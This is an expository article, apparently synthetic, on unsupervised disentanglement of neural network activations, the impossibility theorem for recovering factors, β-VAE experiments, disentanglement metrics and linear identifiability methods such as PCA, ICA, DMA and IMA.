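# Unsupervised disentanglement of neural network representations and the labelling of recovered concepts by users

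## From network activations to named concepts

Unsupervised disentanglement of neural network representations is the attempt to split a trained network's internal activity into separate factors without specifying those factors in advance. The method produces the factors as unlabelled numbers. A person, or now often a language model, then examines the inputs associated with each factor and names it, for example "darkness" or "plural noun". Researchers hope the named factors explain why the network produces its outputs, including the wrong ones.

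A ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, classified a photograph of a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, traced the mistake to a part of the network that responds to dark pictures. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the network had learned this association.

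### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation for that input. In a ResNet50, the layer just before the class scores has 2,048 neurons, so it turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

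Reading a network's activations one neuron at a time sometimes works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that respond to curves of one particular orientation. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images they generated to activate the neuron most strongly showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

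A network can end up with polysemantic neurons in at least two ways, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One is rotation, where the properties are perfectly separate but their directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that "striped" pushes the activation along (0.8, 0.6) while "dark" pushes it along (−0.6, 0.8). The second neuron responds to both. An image that is striped to strength 2 and dark to strength 1 produces the activation 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2). Multiplying this entry by entry with the "striped" direction and adding the results gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and doing the same with the "dark" direction gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so both strengths can be recovered exactly.

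The other way is crowding, or superposition, in which the network represents more properties than the layer has dimensions. If the two-neuron layer also represents "furry", along (0, 1), its three directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A furry animal without stripes then gives a reading of 0.6 for "striped". This interference does little harm as long as most properties are absent from most inputs, because it is then rare.

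Some of the apparent mixing of concepts in language models may come from words with more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both the financial and the river sense counts as polysemantic on the usual measures, though it may only be responding to the written word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the neurons shared between two senses to the shared word and only a small remainder to superposition.

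Rotation and crowding both suggest analysing directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one per neuron, and treating a concept as a direction means assuming that the activation moves along it when the concept is present. The activation can then be written as h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation, each φ is a direction, and each α is the strength of that direction for a given input. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

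Researchers have not settled how far concepts correspond to single directions in a network's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this idea as a useful approximation. Researchers can detect many concepts along a single direction, and can change a network's behaviour by adding or subtracting that direction, but they have also documented concepts that occupy several dimensions or a curved surface. Most methods for splitting activations still assume that concepts are directions.

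### Factors, concepts, annotations and labels

Papers in this area use the same few words for different things, so it helps to fix them.

A ground-truth factor is a quantity that varied when the data were produced. Shapes3D, a collection of computer-rendered scenes that researchers often use for testing, has known factors because a program set the floor colour, wall colour, object shape and so on for every image. For photographs of birds, one can guess that wingspan and beak length are among the factors, but nobody knows all of them.

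A recovered factor is a direction or unit that an unsupervised method extracts from activations, before anyone has named it. Recovered factors and ground-truth factors need separate terms because they may not match. A representation is disentangled when each of its units carries information about at most one ground-truth factor.

A concept is a category or property that a person can recognise and use, such as "striped". Barez and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a description for it. Under the narrower definition, a recovered factor can contribute to the network's computation without corresponding to any concept.

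Annotations and labels are easy to confuse because machine-learning papers often call both "labels". An annotation is a mark that a person puts on an example to record, for instance, whether a photograph contains stripes. A label is the wording that someone attaches to a factor after a method has recovered it, so it describes part of a network rather than the data. A wrong label misdescribes the factor on every photograph where it is active, while a wrong annotation misdescribes only one photograph.

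"Without supervision" means without annotations of the concepts in question. The network under study may well have learned from annotated images, as the ResNet50 did from photographs marked with their class.

### Choosing the concept first

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for connecting a network's activations with concepts that a person chooses. An analyst picks a concept, say "striped", and gathers photographs of striped things along with a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The method doesn't need much data, and some of the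 paper's experiments used 30 images from a search engine.

The analyst can use the vector v to test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". Let s(h) be the network's zebra score given the activation h. The sensitivity to stripes is ∇s(h) · v, the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves slightly towards "striped". Kim and colleagues compute this for every zebra photograph and report the fraction with a positive sensitivity.

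"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" acknowledges that a set of randomly chosen photographs also yields a vector and a score. Its safeguard is to repeat the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random sets, and to keep a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

The method starts with a named concept, so nobody has to guess what the vector was supposed to mean, but the vector can still mix in other concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits annotated for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together there, mostly on men, and their concept activation vectors point in similar directions. Editing a portrait towards "necktie" may therefore add a moustache as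 well. Adding a penalty for overlap made the vectors nearly perpendicular, and they identified their concepts almost as well as before. However, the penalty requires annotations for every concept involved, so the method needs even more annotations, which are already expensive.

### Finding the factors first

The alternative to the concept-first approach is to extract factors from the activations and name them afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as finding the roles of given components, whereas the concept-first approach finds components for given roles.

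One reason to recover concepts without supervision is that defining and annotating even a single concept can take a lot of human effort. Leemann and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive.

The other reason seems more fundamental. Nobody knows in advance which concepts a network uses, and a search with annotated examples can only find concepts that somebody thought to annotate. Sharkey and colleagues describe image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An analyst with a list of fish concepts (fins, scales, tails) would have missed this. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, apparently to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not anticipated these neurons, though they found them simple and natural in hindsight. Barez and colleagues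 make the same point about safety work, where the most concerning failures are often ones nobody has foreseen.

The human effort moves to the end of the process, where someone has to make sense of hundreds or thousands of unnamed factors. In an earlier paper, *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts With Objects and Language*, Leemann and others warn that concepts extracted this way are not guaranteed to mean anything to users.

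### The traffic light in five steps

The process involves collecting activations, decomposing them into factors, showing a person evidence about each factor, attaching a label and testing it. Researchers divide this process differently. Sharkey and colleagues split it into decomposition, description and validation. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, extracts factors from activations, labels them, and then estimates how much each factor contributes to the output.

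In the traffic light example, collecting activations means running photographs through the ResNet50 and recording the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. This step uses no annotations of darkness, flames or anything else.

Leemann and colleagues used the simplest decomposition, treating each neuron in that layer as one recovered factor. This does not separate the concepts mixed together in polysemantic neurons. More ambitious methods look for new directions. Some look for directions whose strengths vary independently of each other, while sparse autoencoders look for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input.

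The person labelling the factor next looks at evidence of what it represents, usually a handful of inputs on which the factor is most active, shown side by side to make it easier to see what they share. For the neuron discussed here, these inputs were very dark images.

Leemann and colleagues first labelled the neuron using the method from *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts With Objects and Language*, which assigns words to factors automatically. The method described the neuron as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires". When they later inspected the images, they saw that darkness was a better description, and they used that word in the simplified version of the example at the start of their paper.

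This layer feeds directly into the class scores, so a neuron's contribution to a score is its activation multiplied by its weight towards that class. The darkness neuron had an activation of 1.92 on the traffic-light photograph. Its weight is 0.24 towards "jack-o'-lantern" and 0.15 towards "traffic light", so it added about 0.46 to the wrong score and 0.29 to the right one. The neuron labelled "stoplight, traffic light, traffic, boulevard, transportation system" has a higher weight towards "traffic light", 0.28, but its activation was only 1.04, so it added about the same amount to the right score as the darkness neuron did.

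A label can be tested as a hypothesis about which images produce a high activation. If "candles" is correct, the activation should be high for a birthday cake in a sunny kitchen and low for an unlit street. If "darkness" is correct, it should be the reverse. The traffic light image is already evidence against "candles", because it contains no flame. Leemann and colleagues based their correction on looking at images. A stricter test would be to darken a daytime photograph step by step and measure whether the activation rises. Olah and colleagues ran a similar test on their curve neurons. They drew artificial curves with varying orientation, bend and background, and the neurons responded only near the expected orientation and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated photographs that had activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation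 began to respond.

Shi and colleagues point out that a label can pass tests like these and still describe something the network does not use. In the last layer of a classifier, the weights show whether the network uses a factor. In earlier layers, researchers have to alter the factor and see whether the output changes.

### Three separate questions

Jack-o'-lanterns and darkness tend to occur together, so another method might have returned one factor for "orange glow against black" and no separate factor for darkness. The explanation of the error would then have been quite different. Factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to their order and scale. The assumptions are necessary because an impossibility theorem shows that the ground-truth factors cannot be recovered from data alone.

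"Candles" and "darkness" are two labels for the same neuron, and no improvement in the decomposition would have shown which one fits. The choice matters in practice because a developer who believed the first label would search the training photographs for flames, while one who believed the second would add photographs of pumpkins in daylight.

The factor may not correspond to a human category at all. Among the neurons that Leemann and colleagues list for the jack-o'-lantern score, the second-largest contribution (1.68 × 0.14, or about 0.24) comes from one labelled "batting helmet, patella, spinal column, hindquarter, passenger car". The labelling method gave this label a rating of 2.09, not far below the 2.28 it gave to the candles. The label alone isn't enough to tell whether the neuron is polysemantic, in which case a better decomposition would break it into pieces that people recognise,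 or whether it responds to some regularity in photographs that nobody has a word for.

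## Why the data alone do not determine the factors

A method that splits activations into factors receives only the activations. If two different sets of factors could have produced exactly those activations, more data will not help determine which set is the real one. Such rival sets exist unless we make further assumptions about the factors or how they produce the data. Most research on this problem uses images generated from a few known quantities, so the examples here do too. The argument does not depend on the data being images, so it applies equally to activations.

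### Rotating two factors

Suppose a program draws pictures of a square on a dark background. For each picture it draws two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It uses z₁ to set the size of the square and z₂ to set its brightness. Now define two new numbers:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. w₁ and w₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0, and jointly normal numbers with zero covariance are independent. So w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normal factors.

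A second program could draw w₁ and w₂ from the standard normal distribution, compute z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and then draw the square as before. It would produce every picture exactly as often as the first program does, but its factors are different. Raising w₁ makes the square larger and brighter, and raising w₂ makes it smaller and brighter. Even with a billion pictures from one of the programs, nobody could work out which program made them. A representation with one unit for size and one for brightness is disentangled if the first program made the pictures and entangled if the second did.

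### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same ambiguity arises for any set of independent factors. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more factors whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

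- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones.
- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j at almost every point u, so changing any one old factor changes all of the new ones.

Any process that turns z into data can be rewritten as one that starts from f(z) and gives the same distribution of data. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the data cannot show whether z or f(z) is the correct set of factors.

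Collecting more data does not help. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with learning from annotated examples, where even simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification reach the right answer as the data grow without limit.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the core of this result twenty years earlier, in 1999. They showed that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources behind mixed signals, has no unique answer when the mixing can be nonlinear. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates the result as saying that, without further structure, there are infinitely many solutions with independent components. Locatello and colleagues credit this work and describe their main addition as an explicit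 construction in which every factor is mixed into every other.

### Factors that are not normal

Rotation alone is enough to produce new independent factors when the original factors are normal, because their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. It is not enough for most other distributions. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The rotated factors are no longer independent, since one can only reach its extreme value when the other is at its midpoint.

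The proof gets round this by converting the factors to normal ones first:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the chance of drawing a value at or below it. This gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each of these to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability.
3. Rotate the normal values.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The mapping is f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z)))), where F applies each factor's own cumulative distribution, Φ is the standard normal one, and A is the rotation. Suppose two factors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have the values (0.9, 0.5). Applying F leaves them unchanged, Φ⁻¹ gives (1.28, 0), the 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives (0.82, 0.18). If the first factor drops to 0.5 while the second stays the same, the result is (0.5, 0.5), so both new factors have changed.

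With more than two factors, A can be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) without zero entries. Locatello and colleagues construct infinitely many such matrices as A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. The first entry of v is √α and its other entries are equal, so each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix.

The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Dropping the independence assumption seems to make the factors even harder to determine. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by two distances along the sides of the field or by its distance and angle from the centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, independence counts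 against the second description, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. If the factors may depend on each other in any way, this objection disappears, and one could even declare the raw data to be the factors.

### How β-VAEs try to disentangle

In the late 2010s the leading methods for unsupervised disentanglement were variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE is a pair of networks trained together. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each of a small number of units. The training procedure adds random noise of that variance to each mean, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the noisy values. Afterwards, researchers usually take the means as the representation. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

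reconstruction error + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

The sum measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution. A unit with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to the sum and carries no information. A unit with mean 2 and variance 0.01 for some image adds about 3.8. Encoding precise information therefore increases the sum, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Raising β makes the network encode less information about each image, which also makes the reconstructions blurrier. Researchers hoped that describing an image by its separate factors would require the least information.

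Variants of the β-VAE change its penalty. AnnealedVAE lets the units carry more information as training proceeds, so that the network can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, which measures how far the units are from statistical independence, but they estimate it differently. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariances between units towards zero.

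The rotated factors w₁ and w₂ are just as independent as size and brightness, so it isn't obvious why unsupervised disentanglement should work. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) that with the usual standard normal target, rotating the representation does not change the β-VAE objective. Yet trained β-VAEs often do line up with the ground-truth factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) traces this to a shortcut in the standard design, in which the encoder adds noise to each unit independently. A rotated copy of a solution would generally need correlated noise, which this encoder cannot produce, so rotated solutions are no longer interchangeable.

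Suppose the picture of the square changes linearly with size and brightness. One standard deviation of size moves the picture by 10 in pixel space, one standard deviation of brightness moves it by 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. If size and brightness have separate units, the encoder can put a lot of noise on brightness and very little on size. If the units instead encode w₁ and w₂, both affect size, so both need low noise, which increases the training loss. With β = 1 and a reconstruction error of half the squared distance, the loss is about 1.3 higher for the rotated units. Training therefore favours size and brightness. But if size and brightness both moved the picture by the same amount, every rotation would give the same loss and training could end at any of them.

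### Two scores for disentanglement

To test whether a method has worked, researchers run it on data whose true factors are known and compare those factors with the units of the representation. Two scores are especially common for this comparison.

The DCI score is named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. For its disentanglement part, one trains a predictor of each factor from all the units and records how much the predictor relies on each unit. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for predicting factor j, and let pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ be the share of unit i's importance that goes to factor j. With M factors, the score of the unit is

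Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ

The overall disentanglement score is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance. Dᵢ ranges from 0, for a unit that matters equally for all factors, to 1, for a unit that matters for only one. With two factors, a unit whose importance is split 90/10 scores about 0.53. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor and measures how concentrated its information is in a single unit. Informativeness measures how accurately the factors can be predicted from the units. Results called "DCI" usually mean the disentanglement score alone. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies the disentanglement and completeness calculations to methods for interpreting language models.

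To compute the mutual information gap (MIG), one finds, for each factor, the two units that share the most information with it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the total information there is about it. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors. For example, if the shape in a picture is equally likely to be any of four shapes, its entropy is 2 bits. If the most informative unit shares 1.5 bits with the shape and the next shares 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

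The two scores can differ. If two units both encode size and nothing else, each has a perfect DCI disentanglement score, but the gap for size is zero. DCI is closer to the definition of "disentangled" used here.

Both scores also have faults that matter for real data, where factors are rarely independent. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that the MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. It attributes the fall to the MIG treating correlation between factors as failed recovery. DCI can penalise a perfect recovery when one factor is a function of others. Both scores need roughly 500 examples or more to be reliable.

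### The 12,000-model study

In the same 2019 paper as the theorem, Locatello and colleagues compared six VAE variants, each proposed to improve disentanglement. They trained every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds per strength, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture and ten units. The data sets included Shapes3D, dSprites (a collection of simple flat shapes), and versions of dSprites with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The team scored the models on six metrics, including DCI and MIG.

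The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, in other words from chance. A model with a poorly chosen penalty and a lucky seed often beat one with a good penalty and an unlucky seed, and no method was consistently best. (Sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed.)

Users of an unsupervised method can't reduce the role of chance by training 50 models and keeping the best, because all six metrics need the ground-truth factors, which these users don't have. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes among quantities that need no annotations, such as the reconstruction error and the training loss, but found none clearly related to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and penalty on one annotated data set and using the same choice on another. The table gives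 the share of trials in which a setting chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly picked model.

| | Same data set, new seed | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Picking at random would give about 50%, so a setting carried over to new data is only slightly better than chance. Even with the right setting, the result still depends on the random seed.

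The drop between the rows of the table reflects disagreement between metrics. Five of the six metrics ranked models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but their rankings agreed only loosely on the other data sets. The sixth, Modularity, did not agree with the rest. DCI and MIG were among the pairs that agreed best. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covered more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven metrics. It traced the disagreement partly to different definitions of disentanglement and partly to different ways of estimating how units relate to factors. A claim that one method disentangles better than another can therefore depend on the metric.

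Two other findings from 2019 were discouraging. Stronger penalties made the noisy values of the units less correlated, as intended, but generally made the means, which researchers use, more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

However, in his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that annotating between 0.01% and 0.5% of a data set was enough to train disentangled models and to identify them, even when the annotations were imprecise. This held on all seven data sets he considered. For someone who can name even some of the factors in advance, annotating a few examples seems much more likely to work than training many models and hoping that one is disentangled.

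### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data, but not one that works for some sources because its assumptions happen to be true of them. Locatello and colleagues themselves argue that, for a method to succeed, it must favour some solutions over others and the data must be such that the favoured solutions are the right ones.

The square illustrates the second requirement. If size affects the picture ten times as much as brightness, a β-VAE tends to learn one unit for size and one for brightness. The second program produces the same pictures, so the β-VAE would tend to learn the same units from them, but those units would not match the second program's factors.

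Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how much the published successes depended on the data. They trained several β-VAEs and chose the most entangled one. They then trained another network to alter every image slightly, without changing its ground-truth factors, so that the images became easier to reconstruct from the entangled representation. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same maximum size did not lower the score (0.66), and the alterations did not harm a non-VAE method that uses the order of images in time (0.44 before, 0.47 after). The β-VAE's success had therefore depended on a favourable property of the test images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data share this property.

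Later authors have tried to state exactly which properties are needed. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) gives two conditions on the decoder. Each unit must move the output in a direction perpendicular to the others, and the strength of its effect must not depend on the other units' values. Allen proves that, under these conditions, independent factors are unique up to order and sign, apart from certain ties such as the equal-effects case above. The first condition rules out the rotation used in the impossibility proofs. VAE training encourages both conditions only approximately and on average, which may be why the results are so erratic. The conditions are also quite demanding. Even the bright square breaks the second one, because changing the brightness alters more pixels when the square is large.

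Simon and colleagues present their 2026 result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. They replace the requirement that factors be independent with two others. Different factors must move the data in perpendicular directions, and every combination of factor values must be possible. Factors can therefore be correlated, as altitude and temperature are, as long as unusual combinations such as a heated room on a mountain can occur. Under these and some further technical conditions, they prove that the factors are identifiable.

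This is consistent with the theorem because the new assumptions exclude the rival factors. In the linear version of the square, w₁ moves the picture along (10, 1)/√2 and w₂ along (−10, 1)/√2. The dot product of these directions is −49.5 rather than 0, so they aren't perpendicular. If size and brightness had equal effects, the rotated directions would also be perpendicular, and two normally distributed factors would remain ambiguous. The version of the result for independent factors therefore allows at most one normal factor.

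Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows (invertible networks that turn random noise into data) on artificial data with known factors. The flows without a penalty for non-perpendicular directions fitted the data as well as those with one, but consistently failed to recover the factors. The penalised flows often came close to full recovery, even when the factors were dependent. In a second test, they allowed the noise in a β-VAE's units to be correlated but kept the pressure towards independence. The average DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.18, which is good evidence that the pressure towards independence does not by itself explain the β-VAE's disentanglement.

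It is less clear how much perpendicular directions guarantee by themselves. Allen cites a 2022 proof by Buchholz and colleagues that functions of this kind are in general not identifiable. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the condition excludes the counterexamples Hyvärinen and Pajunen used, but is not known to be enough on its own. Simon and colleagues' result therefore depends on the technical conditions they add, and it is hard to know whether real data meet them. Enforcing perpendicular directions in large networks is also an open problem.

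## Assumptions under which the factors can be recovered

The impossibility theorem concerns factors that may affect the data in any nonlinear way. Explaining a trained network may be easier. The network has already turned each input into an activation, and if each factor moves that activation along its own direction, the only remaining task is to find those directions.

Leemann and colleagues define success for this case. K ground-truth factors z = (z₁, …, z_K) produce an image x = g(z), and the network turns the image into an activation e = f(x), which also has K entries. A method returns a K × K matrix M whose rows are the recovered directions. It identifies the factors if, for every z,

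Me = PSz

where S multiplies each factor by a non-zero constant and P changes their order. Each entry of Me is then one ground-truth factor, up to scale.

A matrix M can recover the factors z from the activation vector e only if e = Dz for some invertible matrix D, meaning that the network encodes the factors linearly. For example, a network might store an object's orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). These two numbers determine the angle, but no weighted sum of them is proportional to it over a full turn, so no M can recover it. Leemann and colleagues tested for linear encoding in VAEs trained on Shapes3D by changing one factor at a time and recording the direction in which the activation moved. In one network, this direction was almost constant for each factor. In another, the encoding of object shape and size was probably nonlinear, and none of their methods separated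 the two.

The premise also rules out superposition, because it allows only as many factors as the activation has entries. But it need not hold for every image. To explain one mistake, such as the one with the traffic light, the factors only need to be linearly encoded for similar images.

Even when the premise holds, D is unknown, so mixtures of the factors explain the activations as well as the factors themselves do. A method needs a property that the ground-truth factors have and mixtures of them lack. Principal and independent component analysis rely on the statistics of the factors, while two newer methods rely on how the factors change the image.

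### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie along perpendicular directions in the activations. Suppose two uncorrelated factors have variances 4 and 1, and D rotates them by 45 degrees. The two entries of the activation then each have variance 2.5, and the covariance between them has magnitude 1.5. The only perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated are those of the factors.

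If the factors have equal variances, PCA cannot identify their directions. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 each have variance 1/3, and their covariance is 0. Rotating them by any angle leaves these values unchanged, so PCA may return any pair of perpendicular directions. PCA also requires the factors to lie along perpendicular directions, which Leemann and colleagues consider rather unlikely in practice.

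Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more than the covariance. It usually starts by whitening the activations, or rescaling them to have variance 1 in every direction, which makes the factor directions perpendicular. ICA then rotates the result until the outputs are as independent as possible, often by looking for directions along which the distribution is furthest from normal. This works because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to normal than the quantities themselves.

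Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution is from normal. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, and it equals 0 for a normal distribution. For a factor spread evenly between −1 and 1, the excess kurtosis is (1/5)/(1/9) − 3 = −1.2. Along a direction at an angle θ to one of the two factors, it is −1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which gives −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees. The value is furthest from zero along the original factors, so ICA can find the axes that PCA could not.

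ICA therefore recovers linearly encoded factors if they are independent and at most one of them is normal. With two normal factors, the excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction, so ICA cannot determine the rotation.

### When factors are correlated

The assumption that the factors are independent is hard to defend for photographs. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. People can easily imagine one changing without the other, but tall people tend to have long feet.

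Suppose height and foot length are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.8, their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.2, and the covariance of the two is 0. The sum and difference are therefore independent, unlike height and foot length. A method that scores factors by their independence will rate "overall size" and "long feet for the person's height" above height and foot length, the factors we wanted.

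Träuble and colleagues proved a similar result for VAEs and other models that assume independent units. If the ground-truth factors are dependent, such a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its representation is entangled. They also trained 4,260 models on data with correlated factors. In one experiment, they strongly correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D. Even the model with the highest DCI score out of 180 had two units that each mixed size with angle. One unit tracked the direction in which size and angle increase together, and the other tracked the direction perpendicular to it, like the sum and difference of height and foot length.

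### Factors that change different pixels

Leemann and colleagues propose disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) for correlated factors. It assumes that, in any one image, different factors affect different pixels, as a bird's head, wings and legs might. The pixels that a factor affects may differ from one image to the next.

The Jacobian of the image-generating process describes these effects in a table with one row per pixel and one column per factor. Each entry is the rate at which the pixel changes as the factor increases. Suppose an image has four pixels, where z₁ sets the brightness of the first two and z₂ sets the brightness of the last two. The columns are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). No pixel has a non-zero entry in both columns, so the mechanisms are disjoint.

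Nobody has this table for real photographs, because nobody knows the generating process. But the network also has a Jacobian, which software can compute, with one row per entry of the activation. A network that outputs z₁ and z₂ by averaging each pair of pixels has the rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). If the network instead outputs the mixtures z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁, its rows are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, ½, ½), which overlap at every pixel. DMA searches for a matrix M that removes the overlap. Here, M takes half the difference and half the sum of the two outputs, which returns z₁ and z₂.

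The network's Jacobian is informative only if the network is what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder. It must encode the factors linearly, and its output must not respond to any change in the image that the factors could not produce. In the example, the third and fourth pixels are always equally bright. A network could compute z₁ as the first pixel plus the difference between the third and fourth, and it would be right for every image the factors can produce. But its row in the Jacobian would be (1, 0, 1, −1), so z₁ would wrongly appear to affect the last two pixels. Leemann and colleagues expect trained networks to be roughly faithful, because earlier studies found that a network's derivatives highlight the relevant parts of an image, though noisily.

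Given disjoint mechanisms and a faithful encoder, DMA recovers the factors whatever their distribution. They can be normal, and they can be correlated.

### Factors that change the same pixels

The colour and width of a bar affect some of the same pixels, so their mechanisms are not disjoint. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the columns of the generating process's Jacobian be perpendicular, which Simon and colleagues also assume. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this condition for nonlinear problems with as many observed numbers as factors. Images have far more pixels than factors, and *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to such data.

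Leemann and colleagues apply the condition to a trained network by looking for a matrix M that makes the rows of the network's Jacobian perpendicular. This condition alone is not enough to recover the factors. In the four-pixel example, the rows of the mixed outputs, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, ½, ½), have a dot product of 0, so they already satisfy the IMA condition. Leemann and colleagues compare this to dividing the sky in a picture into a left and a right half, when an upper and a lower half would do just as well.

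A second image in which the factors have different relative strengths solves this problem. Suppose z₁ now changes its two pixels three times as strongly as before, while z₂ has the same effect. The rows of the mixed outputs become (1/6, 1/6, ½, ½) and (−1/6, −1/6, ½, ½), with a dot product of about 0.44, so the mixture no longer passes. One image with unequal effects would not be enough, because M could rescale the factors to have equal effects and then rotate them. Leemann and colleagues therefore require two images between which each factor's strength changes by a different ratio. They prove that IMA recovers the factors under this condition if the encoder is faithful.

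Linear encoding makes this easier than the general nonlinear problem, because only a matrix remains to be found.

### Tests on images with known factors

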